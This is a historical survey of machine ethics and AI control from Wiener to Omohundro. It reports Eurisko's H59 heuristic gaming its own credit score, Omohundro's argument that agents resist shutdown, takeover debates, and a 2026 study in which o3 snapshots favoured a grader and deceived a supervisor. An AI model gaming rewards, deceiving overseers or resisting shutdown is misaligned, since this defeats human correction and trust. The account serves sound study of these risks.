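# Machine ethics and the control of agents in symbolic-era AI, 1960–2010

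## Symbolic AI, its communities and their questions about agents

Machine ethics is the attempt to make a machine's own decisions ethically acceptable, and is distinct from the ethics of the people who use machines. Most of its early history was in symbolic AI, which reasons with explicit symbols, rules and logical statements that people write or can inspect. Between 1960 and 2010, researchers in this tradition built agents, which are programs or robots that choose their own actions to pursue goals people give them, and argued about what could go wrong. Some doubted that such machines would stay under human control. Others worked on how to stop an agent from doing harm while following orders, or asked whether a program could be a moral agent.

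Much of this is now called alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend, or what is good. A present-day language model acquires its behaviour in training, and its makers cannot simply read its goals from the billions of numbers inside it. The designer of a symbolic agent wrote its goals and rules explicitly, which made them easier to identify, but the designer still had to know which goals and rules to write.

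### A robot hand, three blocks and a plan

The program that set the pattern for symbolic agents was STRIPS, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, which Nilsson and Fikes described in *STRIPS* (1970). They meant it for a robot that would find its way between rooms and push boxes about. STRIPS represents the world as a set of facts in formal logic. Each action has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before the robot can act, a delete list of facts that the action makes false, and an add list of facts that it makes true. If S is the set of facts that hold now, the state after the action is

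S′ = (S − delete list) ∪ add list.

A standard illustration uses toy blocks, and Hendler, Tate and Drummond (1990), in *AI Planning*, included it in their survey of the field's first thirty years. Block B sits on block C, block A stands beside them on the table, and a robot hand is empty. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The action Pickup(A) requires that A be on the table, that nothing be on top of A (A is "clear") and that the hand be empty. It deletes all three facts and adds one, that the hand holds A. Stack(A, B) then puts A down on B. The plan is these two actions in order:

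| Moment | Facts that hold |
|---|---|
| Initial state | A on table, A clear, B on C, B clear, C on table, hand empty |
| After Pickup(A) | hand holds A, B on C, B clear, C on table |
| After Stack(A, B) | A on B, A clear, B on C, C on table, hand empty |

A planner can find this plan by working back from the goal. B is already on C, but A is not yet on B. Stack(A, B) would add this missing fact, but it requires a clear B and a hand that holds A. B is already clear, so holding A becomes a subgoal, which Pickup(A) achieves from the initial state. This method of picking actions by the differences they remove is called means-ends analysis. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had introduced it in their General Problem Solver.

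Nilsson and Fikes added a less laborious answer to the frame problem, the problem of how to represent everything that an action leaves unchanged. In an earlier system by Cordell Green, the programmer had to write axioms stating, for example, that objects stay put when the robot moves, and the program might have to prove again after every step that a box was still where it had been. Nilsson and Fikes listed only the facts that an action changes and had the program assume that all others persist.

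The convention keeps action descriptions short, but it can hide damage from the planner. If pushing a box knocks over a lamp and nobody has put the lamp in the description of pushing, the lamp stays upright in the robot's model of the world. Even if the broken lamp is on the add list, the planner has no reason to avoid breaking it unless someone has also written the lamp into the goal. The planner checks only whether the goal facts hold at the end of the plan, and a broken lamp does not make "A on B" false. In 1994, Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni addressed this second kind of damage, which the agent can predict but has no reason to avoid.

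Planning programs were applied to practical problems as well as toy ones. Hendler and colleagues list among the applications the overhaul of electricity turbines, aircraft-carrier missions and the sequencing of operations on the Voyager spacecraft. But the search for a plan grows very quickly with the size of the problem. Finding the shortest plan is NP-hard even for blocks on a table, which means that no known method solves every case in reasonable time. David Chapman proved in 1987 that planning is undecidable when the effects of actions depend on circumstances, which means that no procedure can settle every such problem.

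### How "agent" became the field's word

Planning research came closest to the study of whole agents. Until the 1980s, according to *A Roadmap of Agent Research and Development* (Jennings, Sycara and Wooldridge, 1998), most AI researchers studied learning, reasoning or vision separately and expected that joining the parts would be easy. Chapman's result and others like it cast doubt on this, since a planner could compute the best possible action too late for it to be of use. Rodney Brooks reacted most strongly, building robots with no symbolic reasoning, only layers of simple behaviours that could suppress one another. These robots worked well in some settings, but Jennings and colleagues note that because the overall behaviour "emerges" from the layers, an engineer has to discover it by trial and error. Unlike STRIPS planners, whose goals are lines of text that anyone can check, Brooks's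 robots had no written goals, and in that respect they are closer to present-day systems than the planners were. By the early 1990s many researchers had settled on hybrids with a fast reactive layer underneath and symbolic reasoning above.

The word "agent" spread quickly after that. *A Perspective on Software Agents Research* records that press coverage grew rapidly between late 1994 and 1996, along with the World Wide Web. The consultancy Ovum forecast an industry worth $3.5 billion by 2000. There was no agreed definition of an agent, but the most cited one comes from *Intelligent Agents* (Wooldridge and Jennings, 1995), which distinguishes a weak sense from a strong one. In the weak sense, an agent is a computer system that works without direct human intervention, communicates with other agents or people, responds in time to changes around it, and takes the initiative in pursuing goals.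 A softbot, or software robot, qualifies because it acts by issuing some commands to a computer, such as the Unix command to move a file, and perceives by issuing others, such as the command to list a directory. MYCIN, the best-known expert system of the 1970s, does not qualify under the similar definition that Jennings and colleagues use, because it gave medical advice to a user who then decided what to do, whereas an agent acts on its conclusions directly.

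Wooldridge and Jennings also list "benevolence", the assumption that agents have no conflicting goals and that each will always try to do what others ask of it, and "veracity", the assumption that an agent will not knowingly communicate false information. Researchers who wanted to study cooperation could stipulate both properties, and much of today's alignment research tries to ensure that AI systems have them. Even in the 1990s, the assumptions looked doubtful when agents built by different organisations had to deal with one another. Jennings and colleagues used this point to distinguish agents from the "objects" of ordinary programming. An object runs a procedure whenever another part of the program calls it, whereas an agent receives a request and may decline it.

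### Belief, desire and intention

In the strong sense of the word, an agent is a system that its designers describe or build using concepts normally applied to people, such as belief and obligation. The most influential design of this type is the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model, which is based on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of how people reason about what to do. An agent's beliefs are the information it has about its surroundings, its desires are the states of affairs it could choose to bring about, and its intentions are the desires it has chosen and committed resources to. The agent repeatedly updates its beliefs, works out its options, filters them into intentions, and acts.

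An office robot might believe that a parcel is waiting at reception and that its battery is low. It could then deliver the parcel or recharge. If it decides to recharge, that becomes its intention, and it does not reconsider the choice at every step down the corridor. This persistence makes the design practical because it saves the agent from endless replanning. It also affects human control, because a person's instruction enters the loop as a new belief or option, and the filtering rules determine whether it displaces what the robot is already doing. The designer can write those rules so that a human order always wins, but the model does not require this.

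Rao and Georgeff (1995) described OASIS, an air-traffic management system based on BDI that was then being tested at Sydney airport. In 1999 Georgeff, Pell and colleagues called BDI possibly the best known and best studied model of its kind among specialists in agent design.

Most of the designers set aside the question of whether a robot "really" believes anything. They could point to John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, who had argued in the 1970s that ascribing beliefs to a machine is legitimate when it conveys the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps people predict or repair the machine. Yoav Shoham observed that one can coherently describe a light switch as a very cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes we want it to, but that this is pointless because we already have a simpler description. On this view, mental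 vocabulary is a tool for handling complicated systems, and "intention" is a convenient name for a data structure in a BDI agent.

### The conferences and the AISB

Work on these subjects appeared at several conferences and workshops whose communities did not fully overlap. The general conferences were IJCAI, the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, whose organising body dates from 1969, and those of AAAI, the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, which dates from 1979. Fikes and Nilsson (1971) presented their planner, STRIPS, at IJCAI. Research on groups of agents began as "distributed AI", with a first workshop at MIT in 1980. Its participants defined their subject as how intelligent problem solvers coordinate, not how to spread a computation over several machines. During the agent boom, conferences began on multi-agent systems in 1995, practical applications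 in 1996 and autonomous agents in 1997. In 2002 the conferences on multi-agent systems and autonomous agents merged with a workshop series on agent theories to form AAMAS. Specialists in deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition, had a smaller series of workshops, which began in Amsterdam in 1991 and drew lawyers and philosophers as well as computer scientists.

The AISB, the British Society for the Study of Artificial Intelligence and Simulation of Behaviour, is older than all of them. Alonso (2024), in *The Early Days of the AISB*, traces it to a one-day symposium in London in September 1964. The next month one of its founders, Max Clowes, wrote to the British Computer Society to propose a study group. Two of the five steering committee members, Clowes and Donald Broadbent, were psychologists. The others were the computer scientist Christopher Strachey, Donald Michie,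 who later led machine intelligence research at Edinburgh, and the statistician Irving John Good, who in 1965 published an early argument about machines more intelligent than people. The first list of sixty members included people from IBM, the Bank of England and the BBC.

The AISB at first served both artificial intelligence and the simulation of behaviour. Members of the Experimental Psychology Society were to have free access to its meetings, and the Medical Research Council took an active part in the 1960s. The psychologists treated a computer model of behaviour as a theory of how people and animals work, and valued it for what it explained. Over the years, Alonso writes, the society became "more AI and less SB". It became an independent learned society in 1974. By the end of that decade its psychologists felt alienated, and they joined the new Cognitive Science Society in 1979. Alonso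 is a former vice-chair, not a professional historian, but he works from the society's own letters and newsletters. The society kept the simulation of behaviour in its name even after losing the people who had most wanted it there. Its 2012 congress, just after the period covered here, included a symposium on AI, ethics and moral responsibility.

### Asimov's laws and Waldrop's phrase

Researchers in all these groups shared one reference that came from fiction. Isaac Asimov worked out his Three Laws of Robotics with the editor John W. Campbell in 1940 and first printed them in the short story "Runaround":

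1. A robot may not injure a human being or, by failing to act, let one come to harm.
2. A robot must obey the orders that human beings give it, unless they conflict with the First Law.
3. A robot must protect its own existence, so long as this conflicts with neither of the other two.

Asimov's robots cannot break the laws of robotics, because engineers have built the laws into the circuits of their brains. The plots come from ambiguities in the wording. *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (Clarke, 1993) treats the stories as thought experiments in design and collects the failures. One robot, ordered to pull a bar "firmly", applies a robot's idea of firmness and wrecks the control mechanism. Another can read minds and tells people what they want to hear, because the truth would hurt them and it counts that hurt as harm. Asimov was pleased that the laws had "just enough ambiguity" to keep supplying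 conflicts. He designed them to generate stories, and the ambiguity that makes them good for this makes them a poor specification for a machine. Clarke took them seriously anyway because so many roboticists and programmers had absorbed them.

The phrase "machine ethics" came from the journalist M. Mitchell Waldrop, who had Asimov's laws of robotics in mind when he used it in "A Question of Responsibility", a 1987 article in the AAAI's *AI Magazine* (Vol. 8, No. 1). The magazine had covered the general subject the previous summer, when "Artificial Intelligence and Ethics", by the theologian Michael LaChat, recalled Norbert Wiener's prediction that AI would collide with deeply held religious and moral values. Waldrop's point was more practical. He argued that intelligent machines will embody values and purposes whether or not their programmers intend it, so people should think about those values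 explicitly. The field, he wrote, needed "a theory and practice of machine ethics".

Jaime Carbonell had written programs in which a hierarchy of goals steered the reasoning in some directions and away from others, and Waldrop suggested that a similar hierarchy could hold ethical concepts. He expected the hard part to be stating precisely what those concepts are. Because a computer knows nothing about us, its programmer has to spell out what people normally take for granted, and Waldrop thought the exercise would be worth doing for that reason alone. The proposal is typical of symbolic AI, since it assumes that a machine can run on ethical concepts once someone has found the right words for them. The AAAI held a symposium on machine ethics eighteen years later, in 2005. Anderson and Anderson (2007) introduced the field to the same magazine's readers in *Machine Ethics* and told AI researchers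 and ethicists to respect each other's expertise, which suggests that the two groups were still getting acquainted.

### Simulation, moral agency and control

Three questions run through the work of the period. One is the question of simulation, which the AISB has in its name. A program can reproduce the outward form of a conversation, a belief or a moral judgement. Researchers disagreed about whether such a program has the thing it imitates, and about how much anyone can learn about people by building it. McCarthy's test for ascribing beliefs is one of the answers, and it is deflationary.

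The question of moral agency is whether a machine's choices can be right or wrong in the way a person's are. A program that consults a list of duties before it acts is arguably more than a tool, but a critic can say that all the responsibility stays with the person who wrote the list.

The question of control is whether people can get a machine to do what they want, and stop it when it does not. Alignment researchers have since named several ways this can fail. A side effect is a change nobody asked for that an agent causes while pursuing its goal, like the broken lamp. Specification gaming is scoring well on the stated measure without doing what the measure was meant to capture. For example, a cleaning robot that earns points whenever its camera detects no dirt can score well by covering the camera. Corrigibility is an agent's readiness to let people correct it, change its goals or switch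 it off. Asimov's robots are only partly corrigible. As Clarke reads the Second Law, a robot must submit to an order to be dismantled, but the First Law cancels the order if obeying it would bring harm to a human, and the robot makes that judgement.

The case shows how an answer to one question can complicate the answer to another. A planner with a well-chosen list of forbidden effects might be safe without being a moral agent in any sense. A machine that weighed right and wrong for itself could find reasons to refuse an order, including an order to shut down.

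## Would machines stay under human control? The argument from 1960 to 2009

In December 1959 Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), gave a lecture in Chicago disputing the popular belief that humans can always interfere with a machine because they made it. *Science* published a version the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). The paper contains the first steps of an argument about loss of control that others extended and attacked over the next fifty years.

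### Speed and purpose

Wiener pointed out that a machine can finish a task long before anyone understands how it is doing it, and then human criticism comes too late to matter. His argument did not depend on machines becoming cleverer than people. To stay in control, a person has to notice a problem, understand it and act before the damage is irreversible. An off switch helps only with the last step. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who falls over because he can no longer sense the position of his body.

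Learning makes the operator's position worse. The simplest game-playing program scores each possible move with a fixed formula, such as

score = w₁ × (pieces gained) + w₂ × (command of the pieces) + w₃ × (mobility),

and plays the move with the highest score. A learning program also stops from time to time to go over the record of past games, and resets the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ to the values that best match the games won. Wiener reported that IBM's program for checkers (draughts) could beat the man who had programmed it after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. The programmer had chosen the factors in the formula but not the weights, so he no longer had a working understanding of the program's strategy.

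The other half of Wiener's argument is about the machine's goal. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, where unsalable bottles bankrupt the owner before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener also expected that learning machines might one day control the launching of missiles. They would have to train on war games, because nobody would survive a real war to learn from it. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might choose a policy that won on points but destroyed the nation. He concluded that people who cannot interrupt a machine in time had better make certain that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they really want, and not a "colorful imitation" of it.

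The machines in these examples are dangerous only if their purpose is badly stated and they are too fast or too obscure to interrupt. A badly programmed factory would not ruin an owner who checked his stock every week. Wiener also compared machines to slaves, arguing that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. This argument is weaker, because the bottle factory has no wishes of its own, unlike the clever Greek slave who managed his Roman master.

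### "Nothing comes out which has not been put in"

Arthur Samuel of IBM, whose checkers program Wiener had used as evidence, published the first reply, a refutation in *Science* that September. *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence*, in *American Scientist*, describes the program as one of AI's earliest successes. The website Today in Science History reproduces the central passage of Samuel's reply in *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*. Samuel wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", apart from the occasional malfunction. He argued that a machine's apparent intentions are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones that follow from them by rules the programmer set. In his view, anyone who disagreed had to believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion.

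Samuel did not change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the subject "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) described Wiener's late preoccupation with automation as "almost paranoid" and his fears as largely unjustified. He was commenting on a 1952 article in which Wiener had been calm and had thought the machine's only dangers were those of our own stupidities in material form.

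Samuel's account can accommodate the checkers program, because the learned weights follow from a rule for learning that he wrote and so count as subsidiary intentions. But Samuel was refuting the idea that machines have wills, and Wiener's argument does not depend on that idea. The bottle factory does only what its owner set it to do, and it still ruins him. To answer that example, Samuel would have had to show that programmers can foresee what their rules will produce. A contributor to an anthology from the magazine Creative Computing (1977) denied that they can, arguing that a program may examine its own performance, diagnose its failures and change itself, and that it is wrong to suppose its programmer can accurately predict what it will do.

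The best test of the point from the symbolic era is Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat of Stanford that invented rules of thumb, or heuristics, and tried them out. Lenat's 1983 paper *EURISKO* explains that the program stored every concept, including each heuristic, as a "unit" with labelled slots. One slot held the unit's worth, a number from 0 to 1,000 that rose or fell with its usefulness. Another named the unit's creator. The journalist George Johnson reports that every creator slot at first contained Lenat's name, but as the program ran, more and more contained the name of the heuristic that had produced the unit.

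One of the first heuristics that Eurisko created, H59, quickly reached a worth of 999. Lenat was excited but could not see what was so good about it. He watched it closely and found that whenever a new conjecture of high worth appeared, H59 added its own name as one of the discoverers. Such behavior was hard to prevent because the heuristics had full access to Eurisko's code, including any safeguard Lenat added. He eventually set aside a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the system could not modify.

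Samuel could accept every detail of this story. Lenat wrote both the rule that gives credit to discoverers and the procedures that Eurisko used to make new heuristics from old ones. H59 followed from these and had no will of its own. But Lenat did not intend it, and for a while he did not understand it. The case shows that an outcome can follow from a programmer's rules and still go against the programmer's intentions. It is an early example of specification gaming, and it supports Wiener on the question of purpose.

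This case does not support his argument about speed, because Lenat noticed the problem, read the offending rule and repaired the system before any harm came of it. Another time, Eurisko produced a heuristic for deleting all machine-made heuristics on the grounds that they were terrible. By luck, this heuristic was among the first that the program deleted, which resolved the fault.

Lenat was also relaxed about Eurisko being in charge. It "always has the initiative", he wrote, and the user could request but never demand. Eurisko added each request to its task list with a very high but finite priority, so another task could still come first. It dealt quickly with interruptions only because some of its rules defined that as courteous. Lenat found that AI researchers enjoyed watching a program keep control but mathematicians did not, so for them Eurisko had to "simulate being a quite subservient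 program". This was harmless in a research tool, but a more capable system with the same design would lack corrigibility, because obedience would be only one of its priorities.

### Machines that design machines

Lenat had hoped that Eurisko would improve the code that controlled it, but its attempts always produced bugs. In 1965, Irving John Good, a statistician who helped found the AISB, had already considered what would happen if a machine succeeded. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design a better one, which could do the same, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention that people had to make, provided it was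 "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Writers who quote the passage often stop before that proviso, as Gizmodo complains. MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* is an example, even though MIRI is devoted to AI safety. The omission matters because the proviso is the only part of the passage about control. The proviso is also somewhat circular, because people would learn how to keep the machine docile from the machine itself, which would already have to be docile. Good also believed that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early, so he did not mean the passage as an argument against building one. In a 1959 lecture he had said that the outcome might be utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give machines the aim of serving people, which is close to Wiener's point about purpose. Good found it curious that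 so few people discussed such a machine outside science fiction, and flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* quotes him as saying that it is "sometimes worthwhile" to take science fiction seriously.

Good's argument depends on how hard each further improvement is. If every machine is 50 per cent better than its predecessor, ability grows without limit. If the gains halve each time, from 50 per cent to 25 and then 12.5, ability levels off at about 2.4 times where it started. Good's premises do not establish which case is closer to the truth. Sceptics could also point out that impressive AI techniques had repeatedly failed to work outside the problems they were devised for.

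### "Too early to speculate"

In June 1972 ten men met at Villa Serbelloni, on Lake Como in Italy, to discuss what machines of human-level intelligence might do to society. *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents* (Powell, 2023) reconstructs the meeting from the archives of the Rockefeller Foundation, which hosted it, and the papers of its organiser, Donald Michie. Besides Michie, the academics were John McCarthy, Cordell Green, Peter Landin and John Alan Robinson. Daniel Bobrow and Robert Taylor came from Xerox, Peter Will from IBM and Takayasu Ito from Mitsubishi Electric. Lord Balfour of Burleigh, of the Bank of Scotland, attended as a "lay assessor". The villa's director thought the group badly needed anthropologists, political scientists and philosophers. Jean Hayes Michie, a psychologist, was also there, but he listed her with the wives.

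Michie circulated Good's paper before the discussion, along with one by Joseph Weizenbaum, whose 1976 book would make him the field's best-known internal critic. Michie left out Wiener's paper, but the group nevertheless raised Wiener's worry about understanding. Green's unpublished outline of the discussion lists "loss of control through inability to understand complex systems", along with a loss of freedom as decisions passed from people to machines. The other risks were mostly about people. Machine intelligence might provide "aids for political megalomaniacs", or help turn a democracy into a tyranny by improving the means of detection and persuasion. The group also feared "international cut-throat competition" in the technology itself.

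They were much less definite about remedies. They considered state monitoring of access to large databases as a remedy for the megalomaniacs, and proposed more research on "program-understanding-programs" to address the loss of control. Nobody proposed to limit the research that created the risks, and they all signed a statement that machine intelligence needed more time to develop. McCarthy said that it was "too early to speculate". Yet he speculated himself in his prepared speech, where he made the hopeful prediction that AI would let people understand the consequences of different policies much better than they then could.

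Powell thinks the claim that it was too early was disingenuous, and explains it by money and politics. In 1972 the mathematician James Lighthill submitted a report to the British government that criticised Michie's research in particular and recommended moving funds away from robots. Michie's plan for the conference in April 1971 had been entirely about threats. By the time the group reported, it had added a list of benefits about as long as the list of threats, including help for artists and a "major (overwhelming)" contribution to science. The dates fit Powell's explanation, though she says only that the Lighthill report might have influenced the change. The political part of her explanation concerns the participants' ideas of the future, such as McCarthy's faith in AI as a guide to policy and Michie's socialism.

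Her charge fits the group better than it fits Michie. After the conference he asked for £4,000 to spend two more years on the subject, and he tried to arrange further meetings in Greece for 1974, 1975 and 1976. He invited a historian and the Labour politician Shirley Williams. He probably would not have done all this if he had only wanted to protect his funding. The plans failed because he lacked money and his colleagues had lost interest.

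Michie had also given the participants a questionnaire about the future, and he put the same questions to 67 British and American computer scientists in or near the field. He published the results in *Nature* in 1973. Most respondents thought machines with adult human intelligence were at least twenty years away, and many said fifty or more. Most also expected such machines to enhance human culture. Of those who answered the question about an eventual "takeover" of human affairs, about half called the risk negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming. The sample was small, but it suggests that concern about control was common among specialists in the early 1970s, though almost none of them worked on the problem.

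### Intelligence, power and motive

By the late 1990s some technologists were predicting a takeover in popular books. Kevin Warwick, a British professor of cybernetics, argued that machines would soon be far more intelligent than people and would therefore rule them. Hugo de Garis predicted a struggle over "species dominance". Hans Moravec, a roboticist, made similar technical predictions but welcomed them. Whitby and Oliver (2000) answered all three in *How to Avoid a Robot Takeover*, a paper for the AISB's conference. They concluded that a takeover was possible but neither inevitable nor probable, because people would first have to make and enforce a fairly large number of plainly mistaken choices.

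Whitby and Oliver began by defending the possibility of a robot takeover against the policy writer Perri 6, who thought the idea incoherent. He argued that to seize power, robots would need judgement and the ability to act together, which purely rational agents lack. Robots could acquire these abilities only by becoming full members of human society, and their rise would then look like an ordinary political career. Whitby and Oliver replied that this showed a takeover would be difficult for robots, not impossible. They cited computer experiments that suggested a strong possibility that some kinds of moral behaviour are rational and so could be programmed. They also thought research on cooperation between software agents might lead to machines that could act together.

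Whitby and Oliver made two objections to Warwick. The first was that intelligence does not bring power, since the cleverest people have never ruled human societies. The second was that Warwick and de Garis assumed machines able to dominate people would want to, which Whitby and Oliver suspected was human psychology projected onto machines. Domination would take great effort, and Whitby and Oliver saw no reason for a robot to make that effort unless a malicious person had programmed it to. They also warned against inferring intentions from how a machine behaves, a habit that Bryson and Kime had examined two years earlier in *Just Another Artifact*.

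The choices Whitby and Oliver had in mind were partly technical, such as failsafe mechanisms and keeping humans as the final arbiters of decisions. They also wanted the public to be suspicious of any technology that became universal, especially by government order. When they presented the paper, someone objected that electric motors were already everywhere and had not taken over anything. Whitby and Oliver replied that motors cannot exchange software with one another. They also considered comparing a takeover to a game of chess, but rejected the comparison because the real world is not closed and has no prescribed moves. A chess player must also want to play, so they advised against giving machines any need or desire to start, and against connecting them to the world "without good reason and confidence".

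Such restraint is easy to recommend to a single, united society. Whitby and Oliver trusted that enough people in power had "the right stuff" to put the safeguards in place, and they did not discuss what happens when restraint means losing to a rival. The Serbelloni group had listed cut-throat competition as a risk for this or a similar reason. Even without a good reason to connect a machine to the world, a government or company in a race may do so because it expects others to do it first.

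The American computer scientist Stephen Omohundro answered their question about motive in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008). He asked readers to imagine a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. It has a probability p of reaching its goal if it keeps running, and a lower probability q if someone switches it off. Preventing the shutdown therefore raises its chance of success by up to p − q, and the robot will do so whenever the effort lowers that chance by less than the amount gained. Asimov had to write self-preservation into his robots as a separate law, which he ranked below obedience. In Omohundro's argument, self-preservation arises from almost any goal without anyone programming it in, and no rule makes it give way to obedience. The same reasoning applies to money, energy and computing power, which make most goals easier to reach, so the robot has a reason to acquire them even if they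 belong to someone else.

Omohundro expected these tendencies in any sufficiently advanced system unless its designers took explicit steps against them. Whitby and Oliver, by contrast, had assumed that a machine would have a dangerous motive only if someone put it there. Omohundro's argument requires an agent that can represent its own shutdown as an event, looks far enough ahead to take it into account, and considers a wide range of actions. A STRIPS planner would not resist being switched off, because it has no description of that event and chooses only from the actions on its list. The argument also does not show that a machine with a motive to acquire resources would succeed in acquiring them, so the objection that intelligence is not power still stands.

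The AAAI took up the subject in the same year. Its president, Eric Horvitz, set up a panel on the long-term future of AI and chaired it with Bart Selman. The members met at Asilomar in California in February 2009. They were mostly sceptical about an intelligence explosion and about any large-scale loss of control. But they agreed that it would be valuable to do more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex computer systems, to reduce unexpected outcomes. Wiener had asked for much the same in 1960, when he wrote that understanding of machines should develop in step with their performance.

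### A purpose that nobody wrote down

Omohundro also discussed Eurisko, taking H59 as a case of a system corrupting its own measure of success. He predicted that advanced agents would guard against this, because a false score would not advance the real goal. This prediction assumes that the agent has the real goal, but developers of present-day language models do not write such a goal into them. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores the model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model may learn to do what its developers wanted the grader to reward, or it may learn to do whatever the grader scores highly.

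In July 2026, researchers at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research measured the difference between seeking reward and following developers' intentions. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards. In one example, a user asks a model for a random odd number, but stray data in the prompt indicates that a grader rewards even ones, and the model answers 4. Prompts usually contain no such clue, and a reward-seeking model then behaves exactly like one that follows its developers' intentions, because the grader rewards what the developers want.

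To separate the two, the researchers changed what the model believed. They trained one copy of it on thousands of invented memos, articles and textbooks describing a world in which the grader prefers some feature f, such as a style of writing code, and another authority D, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. A second copy learned the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking is

grader gap = rate of f (grader prefers f, D prefers not-f) − rate of f (grader prefers not-f, D prefers f).

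A positive gap means that the model tends to side with the grader. The documents have to describe both preferences. If they describe only the grader's, the model may infer that users want the same thing and comply for the users' sake.

The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), applies this to snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a single training run without safety training. In one test, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but then cannot finish its task without it. A late snapshot broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%. In one transcript, the late snapshot described its next action as "explicit deception"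 before taking it.

The researchers checked the method on three models they had trained to please a known party. It identified the right party in most cases, but the model trained to please users appeared to lean slightly towards the grader on three of the four tests. Across 14 coding tests, o3's average gap in the grader's favour grew during training. The growth was clear on some tests and doubtful on others, and Højmark and colleagues do not know why. The snapshots had no safety training, so the figures do not measure the o3 that OpenAI released.

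None of this involves a wish to dominate anyone, so it doesn't affect Whitby and Oliver's doubts about a takeover. The model's makers did not choose this disposition, although Samuel could still say that everything in the model came from the procedure and data they chose. They may also find the disposition hard to train away, because a model that correctly guesses what the grader will reward gets the same score as a model that shares its developers' goals. Further training with that grader therefore does not favor the honest one.

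## Simulating conversation, belief and social life

The problem of telling a real disposition from a good imitation is older than language models. Researchers in the 1960s and 1970s faced a simpler version of it when they wrote programs that imitated people in conversation. Some hoped to learn about the mind from the imitations, while others came to worry about what people would let the programs do.

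### A conversation made of templates

Between 1964 and 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT wrote ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations in English. It combined a general sentence analyser with a script of rules for a particular role. With different scripts, ELIZA could talk about cooking eggs or managing a bank account. The script that made it famous, DOCTOR, simulated a first interview with a psychotherapist of Carl Rogers's school. Weizenbaum chose this role because such therapists often reflect a patient's statements back, which is easy to imitate, and he called the result a parody.

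The method, as Weizenbaum explained in *ELIZA A Computer Program For the Study of Natural Language Communication*, published in January 1966, begins with a search for keywords. A keyword triggers a decomposition rule, which cuts the sentence into parts, and a reassembly rule then builds the reply from those parts. In the conversation that he used as his illustration, a young woman typed "Well, my boyfriend made me come here." ELIZA handled the sentence like this:

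| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Find a keyword | "my" |
| Exchange first and second person | "your boyfriend made you come here" |
| Decompose by the pattern *anything – your – anything* | last part: "boyfriend made you come here" |
| Reassemble by the template *your – last part* | "Your boyfriend made you come here" |

ELIZA rotated through several templates for each pattern to avoid repeating itself. Words for relatives had their own patterns, so when the woman typed "My mother takes care of me", ELIZA asked who else in her family did. It had no rule for "Bullies", which she typed later, so it returned to one of her earlier sentences containing "my" and asked whether this had anything to do with her boyfriend having made her come there. This fallback made the program seem attentive to what she had said.

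Weizenbaum was startled by how people reacted to ELIZA, according to his account in the introduction to *Computer Power and Human Reason*, which the magazine *Computers and People* (1976) excerpted. His secretary had watched him work on the program for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. When he suggested that he might examine people's overnight conversations with ELIZA, they accused him of spying on their most intimate thoughts. He concluded that a short exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

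"Delusional" is stronger than these stories justify, since people also keep their diaries private without believing that a diary understands them. But Weizenbaum explained well why people overrate such programs. Someone who does not know how a machine works can explain its performance only by analogy with human thought, and any human who could do ELIZA's half of a conversation could also do much more. This does not explain the reaction of his secretary, who knew what the program was. Nor does it explain that of OpenAI's head of safety, who in 2023 reported a "quite emotional, personal conversation" with ChatGPT's new voice mode, according to The New Republic's *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I*.

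### PARRY and its judges

ELIZA contained no theory of therapists or patients. Kenneth Colby, a psychiatrist at Stanford, wanted a program based on a theory of paranoia, and he and his colleagues described one in 1971. The program, later called PARRY, played the patient in a typed interview. According to the theory, a paranoid person gives priority to detecting malice in conversation, whereas other people do not search for it intensively.

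*Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews, Distinguish Human Paranoid Patients...* (Colby and Hilf, 1972) explains how PARRY processed an interviewer's remarks. The program compared each sentence with stored word patterns, classified it as malevolent, benevolent or neutral, and then adjusted three numbers labelled fear, anger and mistrust. An insult, or a remark about constraint such as "You belong in a hospital", raised anger. A physical threat raised fear, as did asking whether the Mafia knew the patient was there. Mistrust depended on fear and anger and rose with them. All three numbers fell after a kind or neutral remark.

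PARRY took its reply from a list determined by its levels of anger, fear and mistrust, the topic, and what the interviewer had said before. If the interviewer insulted it when anger was high and fear and mistrust were moderate, PARRY gave a hostile reply, such as "Do you know what you are doing?" An interviewer who had been rude early on could therefore get a hostile answer to a mild question later. Colby's group built a weak version, which only hinted at suspicion, and a strong one, which had delusions about the Mafia and whose variables rose faster. Neither version learned, and each began every interview in the same state.

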